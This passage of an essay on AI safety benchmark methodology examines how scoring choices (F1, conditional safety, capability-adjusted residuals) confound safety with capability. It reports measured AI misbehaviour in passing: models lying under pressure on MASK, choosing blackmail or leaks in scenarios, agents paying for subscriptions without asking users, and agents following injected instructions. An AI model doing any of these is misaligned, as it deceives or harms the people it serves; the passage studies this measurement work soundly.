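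Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error for this reason. But leaving out the refinement term to remove the effect of capability can also remove information that matters for safety, because the term reflects more than accuracy. Imagine a third model that is also right 60% of the time. It is 95% confident on half the questions and gets 95% of them right, and it is 25% confident on the other half and gets 25% of them right. Its RMS calibration error is zero, the same as for the model that always claims 60%. Yet its users can rely on the confident answers and check the rest, which they cannot do with the model that always claims 60%. The Brier score, where lower is better, does reflect this difference, at 0.12 for the third model and 0.24 for the other.

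### Always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge, the test in which a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe, shows a similar dependence on the metric. Its official score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

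A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of unsafe records in the test, which is 0.527, and its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.690. In their audit, Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with usable results scored below this, at 0.30 to 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

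They also calculated specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe, and balanced accuracy, which is the average of specificity and recall. The correlations below cover 20 models:

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA | Score for always answering "unsafe" | Score for always answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
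| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 | 0 | 1 |

R-Judge appears closely tied to capability when scored by F1 but nearly independent of it when scored by specificity. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the metrics are defined. F1 and balanced accuracy both depend on catching unsafe records, while specificity depends only on the safe ones. A model can get a high specificity just by rarely flagging records as unsafe, so the low correlation with capability is not evidence that specificity is the better measure of safety.

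Replacing F1 with balanced accuracy does not remove the link with capability. Unlike F1, balanced accuracy gives no advantage to a model that always answers the same way, but it still correlates with MMLU at +0.71. Noticing danger in a long record of actions probably takes knowledge and reasoning.

The flaw matters a great deal for comparisons between individual models. OpenAI's o3-mini labels 97% of the safe records correctly and has a balanced accuracy of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B labels only 4% of the safe records correctly, and its balanced accuracy of 0.52 is barely better than guessing. Those figures imply that it catches nearly all the unsafe records and has an F1 of about 0.70. The two models therefore get about the same official score, F1, even though Llama labels almost every record unsafe.

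The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion about behaviour outside the benchmark. Among 18 models, after adjustment for capability, R-Judge scores correlated with avoiding blackmail or leaks at +0.41 when measured by specificity, +0.19 by balanced accuracy and −0.46 by recall.

### Harmless because it failed

A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and checks how many steps of each task it completes. The safety score is one minus the average share completed, so a model that attempts the tasks and fails scores the same as one that refuses. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, which also had the second-lowest GPQA score. Its safety score alone does not show whether it refused the tasks or failed at them.

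*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhoneSafety, a benchmark designed to separate these explanations for agents that operate a smartphone. It consists of 700 moments from real phone sessions in which the next action decides whether the user comes to harm. In one, the user has asked the agent to download a song, and the screen shows a page that requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe action is to tap the subscribe button. An agent that scrolls aimlessly or taps somewhere irrelevant causes no harm, but it has not shown good judgement either.

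Every response therefore falls into one of three groups: safe, unsafe, or neither. Tang and colleagues call the share in the last group the capability-failure rate. They then define two measures:

relevant action = (safe + unsafe) ÷ all cases

conditional safety = safe ÷ (safe + unsafe)

Relevant action measures how often the agent does anything that bears on the decision, and conditional safety measures how often it chooses well when it does. Across eight models, general skill at operating a phone had a correlation of 0.906 with relevant action but only 0.239 with conditional safety. The main analysis leaves out 16 cases that a program could not score.

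AutoGLM 9B, the weakest model, would score 90.5% for safety if only unsafe actions counted against it, since it took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases. But it took the safe action in only 19.0% of cases and did nothing relevant in the other 71.5%. An experiment on 200 cases confirmed that agents can appear safe because they are incapable. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% because the agents could no longer see what they were doing, and the capability-failure rate rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

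The two headline correlations are less secure than this experiment. They are Pearson correlations across eight models, one of which is far weaker than the rest. The other figures below follow from the published results for each model:

| Safety score | Correlation with general skill | Rank correlation | Correlation without AutoGLM 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant action | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Safe actions, as a share of all cases | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
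| Conditional safety | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Harmlessness (no unsafe action) | −0.01 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between safety and general skill ranges from −0.01 to 0.91, depending on how the same responses are scored. Without AutoGLM, the range across the four scores is only 0.70 to 0.79. Capability-correlation analyses normally use rank correlation, which gives 0.61 even for conditional safety, well above the preprint's threshold for a low correlation. So these eight models provide little support for the idea that conditional safety is independent of capability.

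Comparing particular models gives better evidence that general skill does not guarantee safe choices. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had almost identical general scores on ordinary phone tasks, 53.0% and 52.8%, but their conditional safety was 88.0% and 31.4%.

Conditional safety also doesn't isolate willingness as used in the earlier formula, where safe conduct equals recognition times willingness. An agent may tap the subscribe button because it disregards the cost to the user, or because it didn't recognize that the page asks for payment. PhoneSafety counts the tap as an unsafe choice in either case. The conditional score removes much of the effect of an agent's ability to operate the phone, but it still depends on the agent's ability to recognize a hazard.

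Even the capability-failure rate depends on a model's instructions as well as its ability. Tang and colleagues reran five models with instructions that let them act without asking whenever the user's request already gave enough authority. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate rose from 30.0% to 46.5% on the same screens.

### Scoring models on different cases

Another problem with conditional scores is that each model's score comes from a different set of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a relevant action in 72.4% of the PhoneSafety cases, and AutoGLM in 28.5%. If the cases a weak model can handle are also the ones where the right choice is obvious, its conditional score will overstate its safety.

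Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones, and two models each choose safely in 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard cases in which they act. The stronger model acts in all 200 cases and makes 90 + 50 = 140 safe choices, so its conditional safety is 70%. The weaker model acts in 90 easy cases and 10 hard ones and makes 81 + 5 = 86 safe choices out of 100, so its conditional safety is 86%. The weaker model appears safer only because it failed to act in most of the hard cases. A sample of such models would show a negative correlation between capability and conditional safety, even though the models choose equally well in cases of the same difficulty.

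The mix of cases also has a large effect on the real scores. Tang and colleagues report separate results for 102 harder cases in which the safe and unsafe actions are taps on clearly separate parts of the screen. On this subset, MobileAgent's conditional safety was 80.0% instead of 31.4%, and GELab-Zero 4B's was 65.0% instead of 20.2%. The subset excludes harmful instructions that the agent should refuse, on which both models took the unsafe action more than two thirds of the time. AutoGLM took no relevant action in any of the 102 cases, so it has no conditional safety score on this subset.

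InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, has the same problem. Wang and colleagues calculated its score only from outputs in a valid format, which made up 38.7% to 100% of outputs, depending on the model. If a model with 38.7% valid outputs resisted 90% of the attacks in them, its resistance over all cases could be from 35% to 96%, depending on how one counts the invalid outputs.

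Analysts can reduce the problem by reporting conditional scores separately for each type of case. In the invented example, this would show that the two models choose equally well. Analysts could also compare models only on cases where all of them acted, but with many models, few cases would remain, and most would be easy. At a minimum, they should report the share of cases each conditional score is based on.

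### Honesty and missing beliefs

The MASK benchmark similarly separates honesty from accuracy. Its honesty score measures whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs, and its accuracy score measures whether those beliefs are true.

MASK measures a model's beliefs by repeating a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no matters, adding two related questions. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by requesting a press statement for a client who would benefit. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. In the MASK paper, Ren and colleagues checked this procedure against human labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement had been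 true, and its answers matched the benchmark's result 83.6% of the time.

The honesty score is one minus the share of examples in which the model lies, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no belief count toward it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples and therefore scored 73.4%, but no model in the main results was openly honest in more than 46% of examples.

This matters for the negative correlation between honesty and training compute, because Ren and colleagues also found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has stable beliefs on 60% of the examples and a large one on 90%, and each lies on half of the examples where it has a belief. The small model lies on 30% of all examples and the large one on 45%, so their honesty scores are 70% and 55%. The large model scores lower only because it has more beliefs to contradict. But this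 can explain only part of the published correlation of −59.9%. The forum post *a benchmark for measuring honesty in ai systems* reports that other versions of the honesty metric gave slightly weaker correlations that were still negative.

Newer results show how widely honesty differs between models. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private examples, honesty scores range from about 42% to 96%:

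| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 87.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9% |
| o3-mini (High) | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 44.5% |

These scores were already in Scale AI's *MASK*, a version from September 2025, so they do not describe the latest frontier models.

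Scale Labs warns that unclear beliefs raise the score, and reports that the share of evasive answers and missing beliefs is roughly 25% to 35% for each model. That range is too narrow to explain the 50-point gap between the top and bottom of the table, but it could easily change the order of models within ten points of each other.

The leaderboard also includes a few models in more than one setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about ten points higher when it reasoned at length before answering. o3-mini scored 49.7% at low reasoning effort and 46.8% at high effort, a difference within the margin of error. More reasoning did not reliably make these models more honest, though it can improve performance on hard problems.

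### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

The form of the questions matters as well as the scoring formula. Desai and colleagues studied this on a large scale, using two ideas from the social sciences. Tests have convergent validity if they agree with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if they agree less with tests of other properties.

The study grouped its 56 benchmarks by what each benchmark's makers said it measured. Seventeen cover four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 cover seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and refusal. The 53 models answered at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark.

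They then excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored too close to the average model for the ranking to be useful. On the other four, scores depended more on following the required answer format than on ability. The instructions for one of these were to reply with a single word, although 52 of its questions needed two-word answers. 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

Rank correlations between the models' scores were calculated for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Only the ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability than with other kinds of safety, and the difference was slight. This comparison ignores whether the correlations are positive or negative, and more capable models generally did worse on the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks.

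Refusal tests stood apart, since models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

Desai and colleagues also analysed answers to individual questions, using a standard model from test theory in which the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between an AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they checked whether assuming two separate abilities predicted unseen answers better than assuming a single shared one. They measured prediction by AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Assuming separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.012 on average for an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark, the same as for two capability benchmarks. It raised AUC by 0.062 for a refusal test paired with a test of needless refusal.

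Comparing model rankings and predicting individual answers sometimes lead to different conclusions. CALM, a bias benchmark, had a rank correlation of 0.57 with a test of matching database entries, but assuming that the two measure separate abilities improved the prediction of individual answers by 0.063. Similar model rankings are therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same thing, yet the safetywashing argument relies on that inference.

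To check whether a benchmark was mislabelled, Desai and colleagues took its average absolute correlation with tests of a suspected concept and subtracted its average absolute correlation with tests of its official concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). This makes sense given the questions. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly.

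Scores on DecodingTrust-Fair, a fairness test, were more closely associated with knowledge than with bias, by a similar margin (0.14). The test has a model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from attributes such as race, gender and education, then penalises differences between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may predict larger differences and so score worse.

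The BBQ result should be interpreted with some caution. The bias benchmarks correlate poorly with one another, so a moderate correlation with reasoning tests could make almost any of them seem to belong with reasoning. The BBQ score also averages results on ambiguous and disambiguated questions, which correlate with capability in opposite directions among chat models.

Desai and colleagues found that agreement between benchmarks depended more on their format than on the concept they tested. They compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in three formats: multiple choice, short answers that a program checks against a key, and free answers that another language model judges. In a regression that predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed, sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275 and sharing a concept 0.138. When formats were distinguished only by whether a language model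 judged the answers, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

That second result probably overstates the role of format. Every benchmark in this comparison that uses a language-model judge tests refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format, so format and concept overlap heavily. Reasoning and comprehension tests also tend to rank models similarly whatever their format, and part of that similarity appears in the regression as an effect of not using a judge.

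The bias benchmarks provide a cleaner comparison. The gender score on one benchmark agreed much better with the race score on the same benchmark than with gender scores on other benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured racial bias and gender bias, the gender scores should agree with each other. On average, the correlation was 0.72 higher between scores that shared a benchmark than between scores that shared a target group.

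Answer format may explain part of the pattern that Ren and colleagues found in 2024. Their capability benchmarks consist mostly of questions with a fixed right answer, as do ETHICS and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which both correlated strongly with capability. The jailbreak tests, which require judging free-form answers, did not correlate strongly. In Desai and colleagues' data, the one multiple-choice refusal test correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning tests and grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks. But format cannot be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench uses a language-model judge and still correlated with capability at 78.7%.

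### Comparing methods on a fixed model

Comparing safety methods on a single fixed model avoids many of these problems. If a method raises the model's score from 60 to 70, the improvement cannot come from a larger model or more pretraining. Even the Brier score can work well in this setting. If a method only relabels the model's confidence levels, for example by changing every 90% to 80%, the refinement term stays the same and any change in the Brier score comes from calibration.

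Ren and colleagues applied this approach to honesty in the MASK paper. They tested two methods on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. One added an instruction to be honest. The other, representation engineering, trained the model so that its internal activations moved towards those it has when told to be honest. The instruction raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the smaller model and 8.8% for the larger, while representation engineering raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%. The instruction worked better on the smaller model and representation engineering on the larger, so a comparison on a single model can't establish which method is better in general.

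Fine-tuning can also change capability, so researchers should measure capability before and after applying a method. The approach cannot help someone choose between released models, which is what many people want a safety score for.

In the *Safetywashing* preprint, Ren and colleagues raise the more practical objection that researchers easily ignore or override such norms in later work. They cite research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted images, where early papers proposed metrics that controlled for general capability but later work shifted to metrics that correlated more strongly with it. They expect the same pressure wherever a popular safety metric improves with capability, and they prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as RMS calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term.

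This is a reasonable prediction about how people will use benchmarks, but it does not show that fixed-model comparisons are invalid. The evidence is also mixed, since Ren and colleagues note that such comparisons remain common in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

A better design also doesn't stop developers from quoting a more convenient figure. BBQ has both a bias score and an accuracy score, yet Desai and colleagues found that developers more often report accuracy. BBQ accuracy was the only bias result from their set of benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic included in their releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Publishing models' individual answers would be a stronger safeguard, because outsiders could then calculate the scores that a developer left out. Desai and colleagues have done this for all 53 models in their study.

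## Does subtracting capability leave only noise?

An analyst can try to separate safety from capability by ranking models on their capability-adjusted scores. A model's capability-adjusted score is its safety score minus the score a regression line predicts from its capability. Suppose safety scores average 60 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and correlate with capability at 0.90. The line then rises 9 points for each standard deviation of capability. A model one standard deviation more capable than average has a predicted score of 69, so if it scores 72, its capability-adjusted score is +3.

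Wang and colleagues used this procedure in their audit, with ranks instead of scores. Desai and colleagues propose a version of it as future work. Their comparisons between benchmarks do not account for a dominant dimension of general ability. They suggest removing this dimension by subtracting from each benchmark what the first principal component of all the benchmarks predicts.

The objection is that subtracting capability removes real differences between models but leaves the measurement error. In the example, capability accounts for 81% of the variance in safety scores, so the remainders after subtraction have a standard deviation of only 4.4 points. If luck in the choice of questions typically moves a score by 3 points, a remainder of +3 is weak evidence of a real difference.

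### The reliability of the remainder

The size of the problem depends on the reliability of the safety score (s), the reliability of the capability score (c), and the observed correlation between the two scores (r). Reliability is the share of a score's variation that reflects real differences between models.

Put both scores on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best straight-line prediction of safety is then r times the capability score, and the remainder has a variance of 1 − r². Now assume that the relationship is linear and that the errors in the two scores are independent. Errors in the safety score contribute 1 − s to the variance of the remainder, and errors in the capability score contribute r²(1 − c). Everything else is real, so the reliability of the remainder is:

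(s + r²c − 2r²) ÷ (1 − r²)

If the safety score has a reliability of 0.90 and the capability score has a reliability of 1, what remains after subtracting capability has a reliability of 0.72 when the two scores correlate at 0.80, and 0.47 when they correlate at 0.90. If the capability score's reliability is 0.95 instead, the 0.47 falls to 0.26.

These reliabilities are easier to judge as the chance of ranking two models correctly. If scores are normally distributed, ranking two randomly chosen models by a remainder with a reliability of 0.72 gives the right order 82% of the time. The chance is 74% at a reliability of 0.47 and 67% at 0.26, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

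This table gives the reliability of the remainder when the safety and capability scores are equally reliable:

| Observed correlation | Both scores 0.90 | Both scores 0.96 | Both scores 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Subtracting capability from a safety score can leave an almost worthless remainder even when the score has a reliability of 0.90, which would satisfy most users of a test. Measurement error weakens correlations, so a safety score and a capability score that each have a reliability of 0.90 can correlate at 0.90 only if the underlying safety and capability are perfectly correlated (leaving aside luck in the choice of models). In that case, the remainder reflects no separate difference in safety.

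The formula uses only the square of r, so it works equally well for negative correlations. It is less dependable if the two tests' errors are related. For example, if a faulty connection lowered a model's scores on both tests, the errors would partly cancel in the subtraction, and the remainder would be more reliable than the formula implies.

### An old dispute about test scores

Educational researchers met this problem long ago, mostly when measuring how much students had learned between two tests. In *The Measurement of Growth*, Lord (1956) derived a regression formula for estimating a student's true gain and another for the reliability of that estimate. He used a numerical example to show serious faults in the common-sense method of subtracting the initial score from the final one.

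Many researchers came to regard gain scores as inherently unreliable, and Cronbach and Furby's 1970 critique became a standard reference for this view. More than 25 years later, Williams and Zimmerman argued in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* that this view rested on misleading assumptions about the values researchers put into the equations, and that gain scores could be more useful than people believed.

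Mohiyeddini (2026) restates the issue in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* and takes a position between the two. The difference between two scores with equal spread has a reliability of (s + c − 2r) ÷ (2 − 2r), where s and c are the reliabilities of the two tests and r is the correlation between them. Such differences can be acceptable when the tests are precise and people really change by different amounts, but they become unreliable as r approaches the tests' own reliabilities. Mohiyeddini adds that most published studies report neither the reliabilities nor the correlation, so readers cannot check whether the differences are reliable.

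A psychology experiment shows how sharply reliability can drop. Khng and Lee (2014), in *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, asked students to count symbols on a screen. In some trials the symbols were digits that conflicted with the count, such as three 2s. To isolate the effect of the conflict, they predicted each student's reaction time in these trials from the student's time in trials without conflict, and kept the difference between the actual and predicted times.

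The average reaction times had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93. But times with and without conflict correlated at about 0.9, and the remainders had reliabilities of only 0.05 and 0.25, depending on which conflict-free trials were the baseline. Khng and Lee then divided each reaction time by accuracy. The new scores were just as reliable but correlated with each other at only about 0.7, and the reliabilities of the remainders rose to 0.75 and 0.77. These figures come from the standard formulas, so they illustrate the arithmetic but don't independently confirm it.

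A remainder can also be nearly as reliable as the original scores. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* reports on a questionnaire about rumination that people completed twice. The two sets of scores had reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.95 and correlated at only 0.55. The remainder had a reliability of 0.90, which is also the value the formula above gives.

A good test can have low reliability. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that a difference score has little real variation to detect if nobody changes much or if everybody changes by the same amount. Similarly, a very precise safety benchmark could still leave an unreliable remainder because models of equal capability really are about equally safe. The analyst would have learned something about the models, but still couldn't use the remainder to rank them.

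### How precise are current benchmarks?

AI benchmarks can be longer than tests for people, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, notes that measurement error becomes negligible on a long enough test, and concludes that reliability is generally not a concern for benchmarks.

That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary scores, but the remainder after subtracting capability requires more precise measurement. If the benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 points has 250 questions and models get about half of them right, chance in the choice of questions produces an error of about 3.2 points. The score then has a reliability of 0.90, but the remainder has a reliability of only 0.47, even with a perfect capability score. With 2,500 questions, the error falls to 1 point and the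 reliability of the remainder rises to 0.90.

In their audit, Wang and colleagues estimated each test's reliability by splitting its questions in half at random, correlating the models' scores on the two halves, and adjusting the result to the full length of the test. Reliability was 0.96 for MMLU and AgentHarm and 0.97 for GPQA and the jailbreak test, but only 0.70 for the test of blackmail and leaking.

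The formula can turn such estimates into approximate reliabilities for the remainders. These figures assume a reliability of 0.96 for the capability measure:

| Safety score | Reliability | Correlation with capability | Reliability of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.97 | +0.08 | 0.97 |
| R-Judge, official score | 0.96 | +0.76 (MMLU only) | 0.85 |
| Avoiding blackmail or leaks | 0.70 | −0.44 | 0.62 |

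In these three cases, subtracting capability leaves more than noise. R-Judge's official score has the flaws described earlier, but it is precise enough that some signal remains after the subtraction, even though the score correlates fairly strongly with capability. The test that was least reliable before the subtraction has the weakest remaining signal.

The reliability of 0.70 also depends on what counts as error. The blackmail and leaking test records 100 decisions for each model, which gives a typical standard error of 4 points. Scores vary between models by 26 points, so this kind of error alone would imply a reliability of 0.98. But models' scores in the blackmail scenarios correlate only moderately with their scores in the leaking scenarios, at 0.54. Repeating the same scenarios would make the score for each half more precise, but it would not make the halves agree. To measure a general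 tendency to avoid such behaviour, the test needs more kinds of scenarios.

The way researchers administer a test can also add error. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study that showed models a few example answers before each question. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on the four they excluded because of answer formatting. These averages are rough because only three models appeared in both studies. Longer benchmarks would not fix a formatting problem.

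The 12 capability benchmarks in the preprint by Ren and colleagues have an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. This implies a reliability of about 0.96 for a capability score made from them, if anything specific to a single benchmark counts as error. QuALITY correlates with that score at 0.888. If QuALITY's reliability is 0.90, what remains after subtracting capability has a reliability of only 0.38. That rises to 0.66 if QuALITY's reliability is 0.96, and to 0.76 if it is 0.98. Sycophancy has a weaker correlation with capability, −0.668, so its remainder would have a reliability of 0.79 even if the benchmark's own reliability were 0.90.

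The noise objection is therefore strong against a short or inconsistent benchmark that correlates closely with capability, but weak against a precise one with a moderate correlation. Analysts have most reason to adjust for capability when the correlation is high, which is also when they need the most precise measurements.

Testing only models of similar capability lowers the correlation but does not make the remainder more reliable. If a sample covers half the original spread of capability, a correlation of 0.90 falls to about 0.72. The real scatter around the line and the measurement error stay the same, so the remainder's reliability is still 0.47. The reliability of the unadjusted safety score falls from 0.90 to 0.75 in the narrower sample.

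### Adjusted scores that still agree

If subtracting capability left only noise, the adjusted scores from two different safety tests would not correlate. The strongest evidence that they can comes from Wang and colleagues, who found a correlation of +0.72 between adjusted scores on AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test across 19 models (interval 0.17 to 0.97 from resampling developers). When they shuffled the adjusted scores at random, they got a correlation this strong only about once in 2,000 attempts.

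Noise limits how strongly two remainders can correlate. Apart from sampling error, their correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so two remainders that each have a reliability of 0.47 could correlate at 0.47 at most. A correlation of 0.72 suggests much higher reliability, although the lower end of its interval would be compatible with quite noisy remainders.

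However, the two tests overlap a great deal. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and both use OpenAI language models as graders. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the correlation as evidence that the tests agree about harmful compliance, not as evidence about safety in general. When they replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by a Gemini model, the adjusted correlation fell only slightly, to +0.67, so a shared grader is unlikely to explain the result.

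Another possible explanation is that some models refuse almost everything. The audit provides some evidence against this, since AgentHarm scores had an adjusted correlation of −0.01 with refusal of harmless requests across 17 models.

Missing results are a bigger weakness. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, so Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation for every possible pair of scores. It was always positive, between +0.46 and +0.78. But if both models were very safe, the interval would run from −0.22 to +0.90, so the result depends partly on which models completed the test.

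The audit compared three benchmarks (R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm) with three outcomes (success on customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail or leaks, and resisting jailbreaks). Apart from the +0.72, the adjusted correlations in the main analysis ranged from −0.23 to +0.37, and none was statistically significant.

These null results do not show that the remainders are noise, because with 18 models the study had only about a 35% chance of detecting a moderate true correlation of 0.4. The true correlation would have to be about 0.62 for that chance to reach 80%. Unreliable scores would also weaken the correlations, but not by enough to explain most of the null results. The largest of them, +0.37 between R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaks, rises only to about 0.47 after correcting for the estimated error in both remainders.

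Differences between developers also suggest that the adjusted scores contain real variation. They accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail or leaks (effect size 0.34) and more than half in resisting jailbreaks (0.57). If the adjusted scores were pure noise, models from the same developer would be no more alike than other models, because random luck with questions should not favour any one company's models.

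Before the correction for the number of groups, the shares were 0.51 and 0.67. With 33 models in seven groups, random grouping would produce a share of about 0.19 on average. When Wang and colleagues left out each developer in turn, the corrected effect sizes stayed between 0.27 and 0.39 for blackmail and leaks and between 0.41 and 0.69 for jailbreaks. The models were not a random sample and the groups were small, so the exact values may not hold for other models. Measurement noise alone is still a poor explanation for differences this large.

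Research on capability benchmarks suggests that the amount of signal left after subtracting general ability varies by benchmark. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used results from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They separated general ability from a part specific to each benchmark, then estimated how both related to model size and training, accounting for who submitted the model.

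The part specific to IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, was strongly related to instruction tuning, with a coefficient of 1.82 and a stability index of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. For BBH, a mixture of 23 difficult tasks, the coefficient was −0.03, and no other recorded kind of training had a clear effect either. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with a clear focus leave more usable signal. The BBH result is harder to interpret because the part specific to BBH may vary for reasons the leaderboard does not record.

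They also found that the strongest models' rankings depend heavily on how analysts measure general ability. Their measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's overall score, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model in the top 1% did. Analysts who adjust safety scores for capability should therefore check whether what remains of a leading model's score changes when they use another reasonable capability measure.

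### Negative correlations produced by arithmetic

Subtracting general ability can also create patterns that look like findings. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models with complete results on five capability benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond (a selection of GPQA questions) and HumanEval, which tests programming. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed it, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the mean correlation was −0.24.

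Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as hidden trade-offs, where models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the mean correlation would be close to −0.24 even without trade-offs.

The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, from 0.44 to 0.46, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its five standardised scores. If a model scores 60 on four tests and 70 on the fifth, its average is 62 and the remainders are −2, −2, −2, −2 and +8. The high fifth score raised the average, which made the other four remainders negative without any change in the model's performance on those tests.

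A model's five remainders always add up to zero, so the variance of their sum across models is also zero. That variance equals the five individual variances plus 20 covariances, because each of the ten pairs counts twice. If every remainder has the same variance v and the mean correlation is m, then:

5v + 20vm = 0

m = −5/20 = −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25

With equal weights and equal remaining variances, any five benchmarks would give this result, even if they consisted only of general ability plus independent noise. Neither condition holds exactly in the real data, which could explain the small gap between −0.25 and −0.24. The mean therefore doesn't show whether the benchmarks trade off against one another or whether the remainders contain any signal.

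Another calculation in the same paper supports this explanation. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over release dates instead of the principal component, all ten correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.71. Release date is not an average of the five scores, so subtracting its effect does not force the remainders to add up to zero.

Individual correlations can still be informative, because the arithmetic fixes only their mean. The remainders for MATH and GPQA had a correlation of +0.59, far above −0.25. If the 19 models were independent and the remainders were noise, a correlation this high would be very unlikely, even for the largest of ten. These two remainders therefore seem to share something other than noise.

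It is less clear what MATH and GPQA share. Krakauer suggests multi-step reasoning, and puts GSM8K and HumanEval, which had a remaining correlation of +0.53, in a separate group for carrying out procedures. But the two groups are not independent findings. One further component accounts for about two thirds of the variance left after the first, with MATH and GPQA at one end and GSM8K and HumanEval at the other. Any such component makes benchmarks at the same end correlate positively with each other and negatively with those at the other end.

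Difficulty could produce the same pattern. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics, MATH competition problems, and GPQA graduate-level science. As models improve, scores on easy tests tend to rise early and then flatten, while scores on hard tests rise later. If an analyst subtracts a straight line from each curve, the remainders for the hard tests will share one bend and those for the easy tests another. These remainders would be reliable but would still reflect general ability.

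The correlation between MATH and GPQA also appeared to fall over time, from +0.92 among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to +0.13 among seven released in the following six months. With so few models, the approximate intervals are 0.54 to 0.99 and −0.69 to 0.80, so the drop may not be real.

Krakauer tested whether the additional component was statistically significant and found that it was not, but the test could not have detected it. To count as significant, the component needed an eigenvalue (the amount of variance it explains) above 1.48. The first component accounted for 4.50 of a total of about 5, which left only about 0.5 for all the others combined. A fairer test would compare the remainders with data simulated from one general ability plus independent errors.

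Analysts can avoid the arithmetic problem by leaving a safety benchmark out of the capability score they use to adjust it. Ren and colleagues already calculate their capability score from capability benchmarks alone. The score that Desai and colleagues propose would include the benchmark being adjusted, but with 48 equally weighted benchmarks the arithmetic would produce a mean correlation of only −0.02.

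### A split-half test for adjusted scores

An analyst can test for noise directly by calculating the adjusted scores twice from separate questions:

1. Divide the safety questions at random into two halves, keeping versions of the same question or scenario together.
2. Divide the questions behind the capability score in the same way.
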